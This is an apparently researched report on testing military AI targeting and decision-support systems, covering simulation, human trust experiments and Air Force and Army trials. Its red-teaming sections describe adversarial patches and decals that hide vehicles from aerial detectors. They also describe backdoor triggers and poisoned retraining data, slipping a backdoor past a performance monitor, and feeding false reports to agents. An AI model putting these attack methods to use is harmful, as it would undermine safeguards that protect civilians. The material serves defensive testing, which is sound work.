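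Testers can measure how long the operator takes over each target, how many wrongly marked targets she approves and whether she notices when a data feed stops. The results are valid only if she behaves as she would in war, so testers have to check that she treats simulated objects like real ones. If every simulated truck turns corners at exactly the same speed, she may learn to spot the fakes within an hour. Testers can check for this by mixing live and simulated vehicles of similar difficulty and comparing her error rates. If she wrongly approves 5 percent of the live civilian vehicles but only 1 percent of the simulated ones, the simulated ones are too easy for her.

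The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends both these exercises and extensive simulation, but it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". It therefore does not cover software that only recommends targets, although errors in that software can also kill people.

### Simulated civilians and enemies

Simulations can calculate radar echoes from known equations, but someone has to write a rule for behavior that no equation predicts, such as when a family under bombardment will leave its cellar to fetch water. The choice of rule can determine the test result.

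Suppose designers assume that 1 percent of a town's 100,000 civilians go out after dark, because that was true in peacetime. If the system wrongly flags 2 percent of those who go out, the simulation produces 20 false positives. If shelling stops only at night and 30 percent of civilians go out then, the same software produces 600.

Checking such a rule requires a record of what people did in a similar town, and the record is worst where the fighting is heaviest. Phone locations disappear when the power fails, as they did in Gaza, and survivors may not be able to describe the movements of neighbours who died. A model can also match the overall numbers but get important details wrong. It might predict that 60 percent of residents leave a district, as they did, but have them leave by car in the daytime when they left on foot at night. A system that scores people by their movements would treat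 the two groups very differently.

Until better records exist, testers can run the simulation under several plausible assumptions and report the whole range of results. A range such as 20 to 600 false positives is uncomfortable to give a commander, but it is more accurate than either figure alone. Testers can also compare the runs to see which missing fact is worth collecting before the system is used.

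An enemy is harder still to simulate, because he can read the situation and change his behaviour. A scripted enemy uses only the tricks that its designers wrote. Designers can instead use a learning agent, a program that plays the enemy thousands of times and keeps whatever works. It may find combinations of tricks that no designer considered, and it can work much faster than a team of people.

It also searches only within the simulator's rules. If the software counts any vehicle under a roof as hidden, the agent may learn to park a tank in a garden shed too small to hold it. The agent will never move fighters in a hay cart if the software contains no hay carts. The altered radar images in Camus and colleagues' test had a similar limitation, because the program could change pixels slightly but could not cover a tank with a net.

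To validate a learning agent, testers can try its best tricks on a test range and count how many work. If eight out of ten do, the agent is a useful source of attacks. The count doesn't include tricks the agent failed to find, which is one reason to use human attackers as well.

### Simulating poor intelligence

To simulate poor intelligence, testers damage good information by known amounts. For example, an army may have to build its computer model of a new vehicle from a few images or uncertain reports, so the model will be slightly wrong. In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) simulated such errors by randomly moving the corner points of a target model. They then generated radar images from the distorted model and measured how a recogniser's performance changed. The target was a test object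 made of simple radar reflectors, which made the errors easier to interpret but is much simpler than a real vehicle, such as a tank with open hatches.

The same method could test a decision-support system. The testers need a town where they know what every building is, along with a complete intelligence file on it. They then damage copies of the file in several ways:

- They age it, by leaving out everything recorded after a certain date.
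- They delete sources, removing all of one informant's reports at once, because a real informant who is arrested stops reporting on everything.
- They add reports that contradict true ones, such as a claim that a headquarters has become a clinic.
- They cut communications, by delaying drone reports for an hour or dropping one message in five.

After each change, they run the system again and plot its performance against the amount of damage. Such a plot is called a degradation curve. Here is one for the age of the file, in an invented town with 40 military buildings:

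| Age of file | Military buildings found | Civilian buildings marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 3 months | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| 6 months | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| 12 months | 22 | 22 | 50% |

Tests at three and six months alone would suggest a slow, steady decline. The result at 12 months shows a much steeper decline, and the testers should add runs at eight and ten months to find where it starts. Measured accuracy can fall in this way. Camus and colleagues made their simulated vehicles coarser by tracing fewer radar rays. Accuracy on real images fell only from 85 to 79.5 percent as the patch covered by each ray grew from 1 to 100 square centimetres, but it dropped to 42 percent at 1,000 square centimetres.

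The testers should also plot the system's stated confidence. If confidence falls along with precision, the officer gets a warning. If the system still reports 95 percent confidence when half of its marks are wrong, she will have no reason to doubt it. She could still use the curve to set an expiry date for the file, such as six months.

One loss can also make another more harmful. An old file may do little harm while a drone can check each building, but a great deal once the drone's signal is jammed. Four kinds of damage at four levels each give 256 combinations. A computer can run them all in a few days, and officers can then try the handful with the worst results.

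The curve needs to be checked against real data. To check the effect of the file's age, testers can give the system a real file from a year ago and score its output against what the buildings are today. If precision is 50 percent in the simulation but 30 percent with the real file, the simulated town changes too slowly. This is one of the few parts of a simulated war that an army can check in peacetime, using towns where it can still visit the buildings.

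### Finding failures and ruling them out

A failure found in simulation is easy to confirm. Suppose testers run a recogniser on 50,000 computer-generated street scenes and find that it labels ambulances as rocket launchers when the sun is low and there is a ladder on the roof. They can check this by putting a ladder on a real ambulance at sunset. If the recogniser makes the same mistake, the simulation was worthwhile, even if most of its scenes were unrealistic. Simulation is also the safest way to study situations that would be dangerous to stage.

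Using a simulator to choose between designs requires more trust in the simulator. The better training method ranked first in Camus and colleagues' simulator, but a ranking can reverse if one design benefits from something the simulator gets wrong. For example, a recogniser that relies on the texture of the ground may score higher than its rival on simulated fields that all have the same texture, then score lower outdoors. A few live runs of the two leading designs would guard against this.

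Ruling out failures requires the most trust in the simulation. If a system makes no errors on a million independent simulated civilians, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below three in a million, but only for civilians generated by that simulator. If the simulator's designers left out people who collect scrap metal from destroyed tanks, the system could misclassify every one of them in a real town.

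## Red-teaming and adversarial tests

An enemy looks for gaps that the designers of a test left by accident, such as a simulated town with no scrap collectors. To find these gaps first, an army can ask a red team to play the enemy. For example, the organisers might give the team a van, a printer, two weeks and a copy of the recognition software, and ask it to drive ten trucks past a drone without the software marking any of them.

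A red team looks for a system's worst-case error rather than its average error. A disguise that repeatedly gets trucks past a drone reveals a weakness in the system. If no disguise works, how much the result shows depends on who was trying, what they knew and how long they had.

### Describing the enemy

Testers start with a threat model, a written description of the enemy that the red team will play. It covers what the enemy wants, what he knows about the system, which parts of it he can reach, and how much time and money he has.

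*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who wants to hide the cars in one chosen place from an aerial detector. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters, and can print patterns and put them on the cars or on the ground around them.

An enemy could have full knowledge of a detector if it came from open-source software or if he captured one and took it apart. Testing against an enemy with full knowledge also shows the defender the worst case. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) objects that existing research concentrates on attacks that need unimpeded access to a model, which ordinary security would probably prevent. But it warns that an attack developed on an accessible model may work on a secret one, an effect researchers call transfer.

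*ARMOR* (2026) tests ways of protecting aerial car detectors against two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker knows nothing about the defence, which the paper considers the most practical situation for him. In the second, he uses knowledge of the defence to design his pattern, which is the hardest situation for the defender. An army should want both results, because a defence that stops only attackers who know nothing about it may fail once its design leaks.

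The rules of play specify which parts of the system the team may access, how often it may try a trick and see the result, and whether the defenders may respond. Each rule limits what the test can show. If the team may not enter the army's databases, for example, the test provides no evidence about how the system handles planted reports. A team that sees the recogniser's score after every attempt can improve a disguise hundreds of times in a day, while a real enemy may have to wait to see which of its trucks get hit.

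Measuring the success of an adversarial pattern requires a control. Suppose a recogniser finds 95 of 100 bare trucks but only 70 of 100 trucks with a printed pattern on the roof. Testing trucks under plain tarpaulins of the same size shows how much of that drop comes from the pattern itself. If the recogniser finds only 75 of 100 trucks under tarpaulins, the pattern accounts for just five of the 25 additional misses, and simply covering the truck accounts for the other 20. That would be worse for the army, since any enemy can buy a tarpaulin.

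### Where an attack can enter

In slides for a research programme called SABER, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight points where an enemy could interfere with a battlefield system, from its sensors to the computers that train its model. A simpler list has five places, including the person who reads the output:

| Where the attack enters | What the enemy might do | What the red team can measure |
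|---|---|---|
| The scene | Cover a tank or put out a decoy | Objects found with and without the cover or decoy |
| The sensor signal | Jam a drone's video link | Errors, and how long the crew takes to notice |
| The training data | Slip altered images into the archive | Errors after developers retrain the model |
| Databases and reports | Feed an informant a false story | Changes in the ranking of targets |
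| The person | Cause constant false alarms | Real warnings that the officer ignores |

The National Academies recommends that red teams study two kinds of enemy separately. One never gets past the army's computer security and can only change what the sensors record, through camouflage, concealment and similar means. The other tries to break in first and then uses whatever attacks that access allows. The National Academies considers computer access the most likely route to a military AI system, so a red team that tests only printed patterns would miss the main danger.

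An enemy can also combine attacks. For example, it might jam a drone's link so that no officer can check the video, then use a disguise that fools the recogniser but would not have fooled the officer. According to Bastian's slides, nobody had yet combined physical, electronic, computer and AI attacks in the way a realistic red team would need.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a popular story about red-teaming from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted a system that could spot people approaching a squad in a city. A squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot that carried the sensor without being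 detected.

Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that the system detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system had learned to recognise people walking, so the Marines moved in other ways or covered themselves.

This anecdote is not a measurement, because it does not include how often the system detected a Marine who simply walked up to it or how often it raised a false alarm. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result was not indicative of what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has advanced since. The anecdote does illustrate how quickly people who know what a system was trained on can find a case its training did not cover.

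Root also recalled that the pair under the box giggled the whole way. A sentry standing next to the robot would have caught them, so the story is about a sensor working alone, not a squad that uses one.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

Researchers have measured one kind of disguise much more carefully, a pattern that a computer designs to lower a detector's confidence that an image shows a car. They print the pattern and photograph it on a real car.

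Du and colleagues tested adversarial patterns on and around cars in a side street, filmed from 40 metres up in a building, and in a car park, filmed from a drone at 60 metres. In one example, the detector gave a car a score of 0.914 out of 1 without the pattern and 0.288 with strips of it lying around the car. The scores of two other cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396 when they had patterns on their roofs. At the 0.5 threshold the researchers used to collect detections, the detector would miss all three cars. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

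*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared results on a computer with results outdoors. For the computer tests, Woo and Lee pasted patterns into photographs of the street, and used random patterns of the same size as a control. The scores are mean average precision, as in the camouflage tests.

| Position of the pattern | Score with designed pattern | Score with random pattern |
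|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Around the car | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| On two sides of the car | 10.9 | 39.7 |

Without any pattern, the detector scored 56.2. Woo and Lee conclude that the design of the patterns caused most of the drop in score, rather than the presence of something on or near the car. This is true of the patterns on two sides, where a random pattern lowered the score by 17 points and a designed one by 45, but not of the roof, where a random pattern lowered it by 36 points and a designed one by 50. An enemy could have achieved most of the roof pattern's effect without knowing anything about the detector.

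The pattern around the car was more effective on the computer, where it removed 86 percent of the detector's confidence on average, compared with 73 percent for the roof pattern. The roof pattern was more effective outdoors. In the side-street figures, which Woo and Lee credit to Du and colleagues, it removed between 66 and 80 percent, while the pattern around the car removed 57 percent in one test and 25 percent in another. The comparison is rough because the computer and outdoor patterns may not have been identical, but Woo and Lee's explanation is plausible. A roof pattern stays in place relative to the car, while strips on the ground shift in the picture when the camera moves or someone lays them slightly wrong.

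A 25 percent drop would lower the confidence score for a car from about 0.9 to 0.68, which is still well above the threshold. One roof pattern in the car park did no better. So a test report that gives only the average loss of confidence can make an attack seem successful when the drone's operator would still see a box around the car.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) imposed stricter physical limits. The decal could use only colours that a particular printer had reproduced on a test chart, had to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle, and could not rely on details too fine for the camera. The researchers tested it in computer-generated scenes containing 2,534 views of vehicles, against models that draw boxes around objects and models that label every pixel. They had full access to two of the models and no access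 to the others. The percentages are the share of recognised vehicles that a model stopped recognising.

| Model | Designers' access | Lost with the decal | Lost with a control of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 (labels pixels) | None | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (labels pixels) | Full | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| RetinaNet (draws boxes) | Full | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| FCOS (draws boxes) | None | 5.3% | 4.9% |
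| YOLOv8n (draws boxes) | None | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The decal was most effective against a model that the decal's designers could not inspect, so secrecy alone is weak protection. Against the models that draw bounding boxes, it did hardly better than the control. Without a control, a red team would have reported a 5 percent success rate against FCOS, one of these models, even though almost any object of that size would have had the same effect.

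The decal made one vehicle, a box truck, easier for SegFormer-B0 to outline. The model often missed much of the truck's large, plain body, and adding almost anything to the roof helped it detect more of the truck. A grey square improved the outline in 96 percent of the views. The decal also improved it, but less than the same kind of decal without a designed pattern.

The physical limits weakened the attack. In one comparison using a smaller decal, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2 percent with no limits to 0.1 percent with all of them. Published attacks that ignore printing may therefore seem more dangerous than they are, at least for decals of this kind.

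All three studies measured hiding, which causes missed detections. A pattern that makes a bus look like a rocket launcher would be more dangerous to civilians, but these results don't show how hard it would be to create one.

### Planted training data and backdoors

An enemy can also attack a model before anyone uses it, by planting examples in its training data. In a backdoor attack, these examples train the model to make a particular mistake whenever its input contains a certain sign, called the trigger. A recogniser might label tanks correctly in ordinary images but miss any tank with a particular mark on its turret. The National Academies describes versions in which the enemy leaves all the labels correct, so checking the labels will not reveal the attack.

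Ordinary tests are almost useless for finding a backdoor. A recogniser with a backdoor can get 97 percent of 2,000 test images right, the same as a clean version, if none of the images contains the trigger. Testing on new images held back from training does not help, because the trigger is absent from those too.

The National Academies calls trying every possible trigger intractable. If the trigger were a square of 16 tiles, each in one of eight colours, there would be 8^16 possible squares, or about 281 trillion. A computer testing a million of them every second would need about nine years, and would have covered only one size of square in one position on one tank. The real trigger could instead be a tarpaulin, a pair of objects or a change in shading too faint for a person to notice.

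The National Academies recommends making it hard to plant a backdoor in a model, mainly by controlling who can access the training data. It also recommends software that monitors a model in use and reacts when performance drops. Testers can check the monitor by planting their own backdoor, triggering it and recording whether the monitor detects it.

This is a sound test of the monitor, but it covers only attacks that damage overall performance. If an enemy uses its trigger on 20 trucks among 10,000 vehicles, the model's detection rate falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. The monitor will probably treat that as ordinary variation, even if the 20 trucks carried the enemy's headquarters.

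Controlling access also leaves a gap, because armies retrain their models on images from the war. An enemy who knows this can influence the training data by choosing what he shows to the drones. For example, he could drive real tanks under farm covers for a month, so that analysts label them as tractors and developers train the next version on those labels. Quick retraining helps a model keep up with new disguises, but it also lets the enemy shape what the model learns. The National Academies calls this an inherent trade-off.

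A red team can measure how many planted images it takes to corrupt an image recogniser. It could add 10, 50 and 200 altered images to copies of an archive of 8,000, retrain the recogniser on each copy, and count the errors on test images with and without the trigger. Judging the risk from these results would still require an estimate of how many images an enemy could plant. DARPA's *SABER* programme page says that researchers have confirmed the theoretical risk of planted data, printed patterns and stolen models, usually under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. It adds that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in practice in operational settings.

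### False reports and false alarms

An enemy can mislead software that reads intelligence reports without access to the software, by giving a false story to someone whose reports it will read. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes giving a military agent the same instruction both with genuine background information and with information that a red team has manipulated, then comparing the agent's interpretations with what the operator meant. The paper illustrates its wider framework with an invented drone mission but reports no trial of this test.

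Any trial would need a third version of each instruction, with extra reports that are true but irrelevant. Suppose an agent interprets 94 of 100 instructions correctly with the genuine file, 88 with the irrelevant reports added and 70 with false reports of the same length added instead. The agent makes 24 more errors with the false reports than with the genuine file, six due to clutter and 18 due to the false content. A better search tool would help with the six but not the 18.

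Human analysts should judge the same files. If a false report convinces nine careful analysts out of ten, an agent that is also fooled does no worse than the staff it assists. But failing to show the officer that its conclusion rested on that one report would still be a fault.

Finally, a red team can target the officer using the system. It might cause 40 false alarms a day for a week, then stage one real intrusion and record whether anyone responds. Sahoo warns of a related trick in which an enemy sets off a system's safeguards so that the army's own rules restrict a system that is working properly. The National Academies found that the effect of attacks on teams of people and AI was not well understood. Measuring that effect requires testing people and the model together.

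### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. It announced one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019. According to DARPA (2019), existing defences protected models only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was meant to produce defences against a wider range of attacks.

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released a testbed, data sets and software tools from GARD so other researchers could test their own defences. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024 and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. DARPA's Matt Turek said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and added noise.

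That judgement comes from the agency that funded the work. The National Academies was less encouraging in 2023, four years after the programme was announced. It found that defences were still designed against known attacks and did not work against new ones. Making a model more robust also often lowered its ordinary performance, and researchers did not understand this trade-off even on standard data sets.

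The Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme tests whole systems. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in a DARPA article that there is no well-developed way to find vulnerabilities in AI systems that armed forces already use. His slides describe a 24-month programme with two nine-month exercises. In the first, a red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team attacks each system four times, after one, three, six and nine months.

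DARPA's programme page sets out these aims but gives no results. Even good results would answer only part of an officer's question about a marked building, because speed and mission success do not measure how often a system marks a civilian. The programme covers vehicles and drones, but not software that ranks targets from reports.

### What a failed attack shows

Shrestha and colleagues also printed decals and tested them outdoors, where they detected no effect. But the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3 percent, and the rate in simulation had been 12.1 percent, so it is unclear whether the decals were any less effective outdoors.

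The arithmetic is the same as for errors about civilians. If 21 independent attempts all failed, that would rule out success rates above 13.3 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent would take about 300 failed attempts.

Even if a model fails 300 tests with one decal, those tests cover only one trick. When Shrestha and colleagues redesigned their decal in simulation with three random sets of eight colours, similar in brightness and intensity, the three versions hid 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 percent of vehicles from the same model. A red team that happened to choose the first set would have reported that the system was much safer than a team that chose the third.

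Failures by several teams are stronger evidence than a failure by one, provided the teams tried different methods. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier group that printed patterns to fool overhead detectors, found it much harder than expected, and concluded that the real threat might be lower than previous work had suggested. An army could reasonably infer that printed patterns are a difficult way to hide a vehicle, but not that vehicles are difficult to hide, since branches and netting are cheaper and lowered the detector's scores by more than 25 points in the Dutch camouflage tests.

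SABER's targets imply that a red team's early failures are weak evidence that a vehicle is safe. Bastian's slides set a goal of raising the red team's score by 40 percent between the first attack and the fourth. If the team achieves that against the same vehicle, a test that stopped after the first month would have made the vehicle look safer than it was.

### Counting the effort

A defender of red-teaming can reply that a test is useful if it measures how much effort each successful attack takes, even if it doesn't prove a system unbreakable. An army can then buy the system that is harder to fool. If a team needs 40 hours to fool one recogniser and 400 to fool another, the second is presumably the better choice. The measure of enemy speed that the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed is based on the same idea.

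When a red team fails to get in, the result is more useful to a commander if it includes how long the team tried. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour and fails for 400 hours, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that such a team would need more than about 133 hours on average to succeed.

But one success gives a poor estimate of the average time to success. Under the same assumption, a single success after 40 hours is compatible with a true average between 11 and 1,580 hours. Ten successes in 400 hours narrow the range to between 23 and 83 hours. Comparing two systems therefore takes several teams. Half of them should attack the systems in the opposite order, because a team that has broken one recogniser will be quicker with the next.

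SABER combines effort and damage in one score:

red-team effectiveness = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed, while T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to one, and the score depends heavily on them. Suppose a cheaper attack halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5, T = 0.4, C = 0.3), and a slower one almost stops it (P = 0.1, T = 0.7, C = 0.4). With equal weights, both attacks score 2.5. If damage gets a weight of 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each, the cheaper attack scores 2.1 and the slower one 5.3. A commander who faces a rich enemy should care most about damage, so she needs to see P, T and C separately.

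Bastian's slides call the inverse of this score a proxy for security risk. But the inverse falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging, so anyone who reads it as a measure of risk will rank riskier systems as safer.

Effort in a test also differs from effort in a war. Four people need 100 hours each to do 400 hours of work, but a state with 200 specialists could do it in a morning if they can divide the task. The enemy also has to discover a trick only once. If he spends 400 hours designing a cover and then puts it on 1,000 trucks, the design work comes to 24 minutes per truck. A red team should therefore record both the time it took to find the trick and the time an ordinary crew needs to copy it.

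## Trials with operators and equipment

A truck's disguise can fool the recognition software and still fail if an officer watching the same video notices something odd. An officer can also reject a target that the software marked correctly. Since the decision to strike depends on both the software and the officer, testers have to score them together.

The invented system in the earlier example marked 60 buildings as military and was right about 40, a precision of 67 percent. Suppose three officers each review those 60 marks.

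| Officer (invented) | Correct marks approved (of 40) | Wrong marks approved (of 20) | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with plenty of time | 36 | 5 | 88% |
| Rushed | 39 | 18 | 68% |
| Distrustful | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The rushed officer's review barely improves on the software's results. The distrustful officer has the best precision but rejects 30 of the 40 military buildings that the software marked. None of the officers finds the 10 military buildings that the software missed, because they look only at what it marked.

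Testers therefore need several measures. The careful officer caught 75 percent of the errors and rejected 10 percent of the correct advice. Testers should report her decision time with those figures, since she may do much worse with less time. They also need to know how closely her trust follows the system's real accuracy. If the system is right 90 percent of the time by day and 50 percent at night, she should approve a smaller share of its marks at night. A simple measure is the share of correct advice she follows minus the share of wrong advice she follows. The careful officer scores 65 points and the rushed one 7.5, while someone who approved everything would score zero.

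Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Established practice had been to default to the automated settings. Psychologists call the opposite mistake, rejecting sound automated advice, algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people rely on AI too little more often than too much, though this varies with context.

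### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft, with some of its features hidden, belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Random advice contradicts about half of all answers, so they must have switched in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed with them, assuming that few changed an answer the advice supported. The estimated chance of switching on an AI's advice was 19 percent for people least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those moderately familiar, and 22 percent for the most familiar. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people rely on it more, although the experiment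 compared people with different levels of familiarity and did not teach anyone about AI.

Switching was sometimes reasonable, however, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. In five practice rounds without a time limit, people averaged 2.65 correct answers, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as the civilians. The exact rates are unclear because the paper's tables give 14 and 23 percent, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. The cadets also got 77 percent of practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Their higher accuracy may explain only a little of the difference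 in switching, since each additional correct practice answer in the larger survey was associated with a drop of only about one percentage point.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable, but the label here was no guide to accuracy because the advice was equally likely to be wrong either way. The result also shows that a claim about testing can change future officers' decisions, so an inflated test report could lead them to approve more errors.

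Volunteers did worse in a simulated drone war that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The 135 volunteers saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and each person had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer, and the person chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

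People were right 72.1 percent of the time before hearing the robot. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. These figures imply that they changed about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. They therefore had some sense of when they were wrong, but followed bad advice more than half the time. They had no time limit for the second decision, so haste does not explain the reversals. However, the task tested memory, and people could not check the robot's claim against the picture on the screen, so an officer with live video of a building could do better.

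In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 36 trained, active-duty military operators who searched sonar images of the sea floor for underwater threats. The researchers had inserted artificial targets into real recordings. Software highlighted possible targets, but it missed some and raised false alarms. The operators went without sleep for more than 24 hours, during which they completed one session without the software and three with it.

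The operators' accuracy with the software held steady as they tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters because operators' confidence ratings help decide what the navy sends to investigate an object. They also came to trust the software less, although its behaviour had not changed. The study can't show how much the software protected them from the effects of fatigue, because their only session without it took place while they were alert.

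In all these experiments, participants knew that a mistake would not kill anyone. Real stakes might make people more careful, or more willing to put some of the blame on a machine.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared officers with planning software in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). According to MeriTalk, developers watched officers work without software, then built tools and tested them. The tools propose courses of action, such as which aircraft should strike which target with which weapon.

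After the first experiment, in summer 2025, the Air Force claimed a sevenfold increase in speed with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters those figures, added that some of the software's plans would not work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

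Officials described the same experiment more favourably. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, said the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". It also reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. This remains a prediction until someone tests the changed algorithm on new problems. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also noted the contrast between Claude's caution and the Air Force's press release.

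Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer would need 100 hours to check 6,000 solutions at one minute each. In practice, she would check only the few that the software ranked highest, so testers should report how many of those are valid.

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the best-known result. Seven teams supplied tools, and officers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the people's plans. The people's plans took about 19 minutes. The Air Force scored the plans itself.

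Comparing the best tool with people in general favours the software. To find out how good that tool is, the Air Force would have to test it again on new problems. The scoring would be more convincing if the judges did not know which plans came from software. Henley does not say how many plans either percentage is based on.

Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the officers' normal training, such as protecting a drifting ship, and used unclassified substitutes for the officers' usual networks and data. Everyone got about 20 pages of briefing documents. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its software could use them. The 97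 percent therefore measures performance on well-prepared information, and is little evidence of how the software would handle stale or contradictory reports.

Weather was also mostly missing because the simulation could not fully include it, so staff added events such as airfield closures by hand. The missing weather made the third experiment a weak test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described after the second.

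According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use, and proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. If each step were 97 percent reliable, errors were independent and nobody caught them, only 67 percent of plans would be free of mistakes.

The percentages are for people and software working separately, so they do not show how often an officer choosing among the software's plans picks one that works. A unit that studies human performance collected data on workload and teamwork in the second experiment, according to the U.S. Air Force, which summarised the findings as confirming that AI can speed up decisions while people stay central. One officer in the third experiment said that some of the tools' plans were only "about 80% solutions" but that her trust in the tools grew as she used them, which is a good sign only if the tools are reliable.

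Claims about speed still come before the evidence on errors. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force saw faster decisions in a May 2026 experiment, while the data were still being analyzed.

### Scarlet Dragon

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has tried out the Maven Smart System with real units and equipment in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to the Department of War, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year. In exercise 26-1, soldiers loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport plane and unloaded it while receiving target data through Maven. This tests whether the data reach the crew in time, which cannot be tested with recorded images.

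The corps also uses the exercises to develop Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how soldiers and software companies improve the system from one exercise to the next. This is a good way to build usable software, but the exercise results are weaker evidence of performance than results from a test the developers had not seen.

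The most widely quoted result is about staffing. According to C4ISRNET, CSET found that the corps had matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues put the corps's team at 20 people. That is a large saving in labour, but it does not show how many targets the staff identified correctly, which an exercise could easily measure.

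CSET also describes an ultimate goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Some decisions are routine, but a trial should measure how many errors people catch in 72 seconds before an army adopts that pace.

### Planting errors in a trial

Medical researchers have already run this kind of trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures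 were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

An army could plant errors in the same way. Suppose testers prepare 400 cases in which they know what each building is. The evidence is ordinary in 360 of them, and in the other 40 the enemy has used deception, such as by putting a radio mast on an empty school. The analysts don't know which cases involve deception. Some judge the cases without the software, others judge them with it, and the software also judges them by itself.

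| Who decides (invented) | Errors in 360 ordinary cases | Errors in 40 deceptive cases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Software alone | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Analysts with software | 14 | 26 | 40 |

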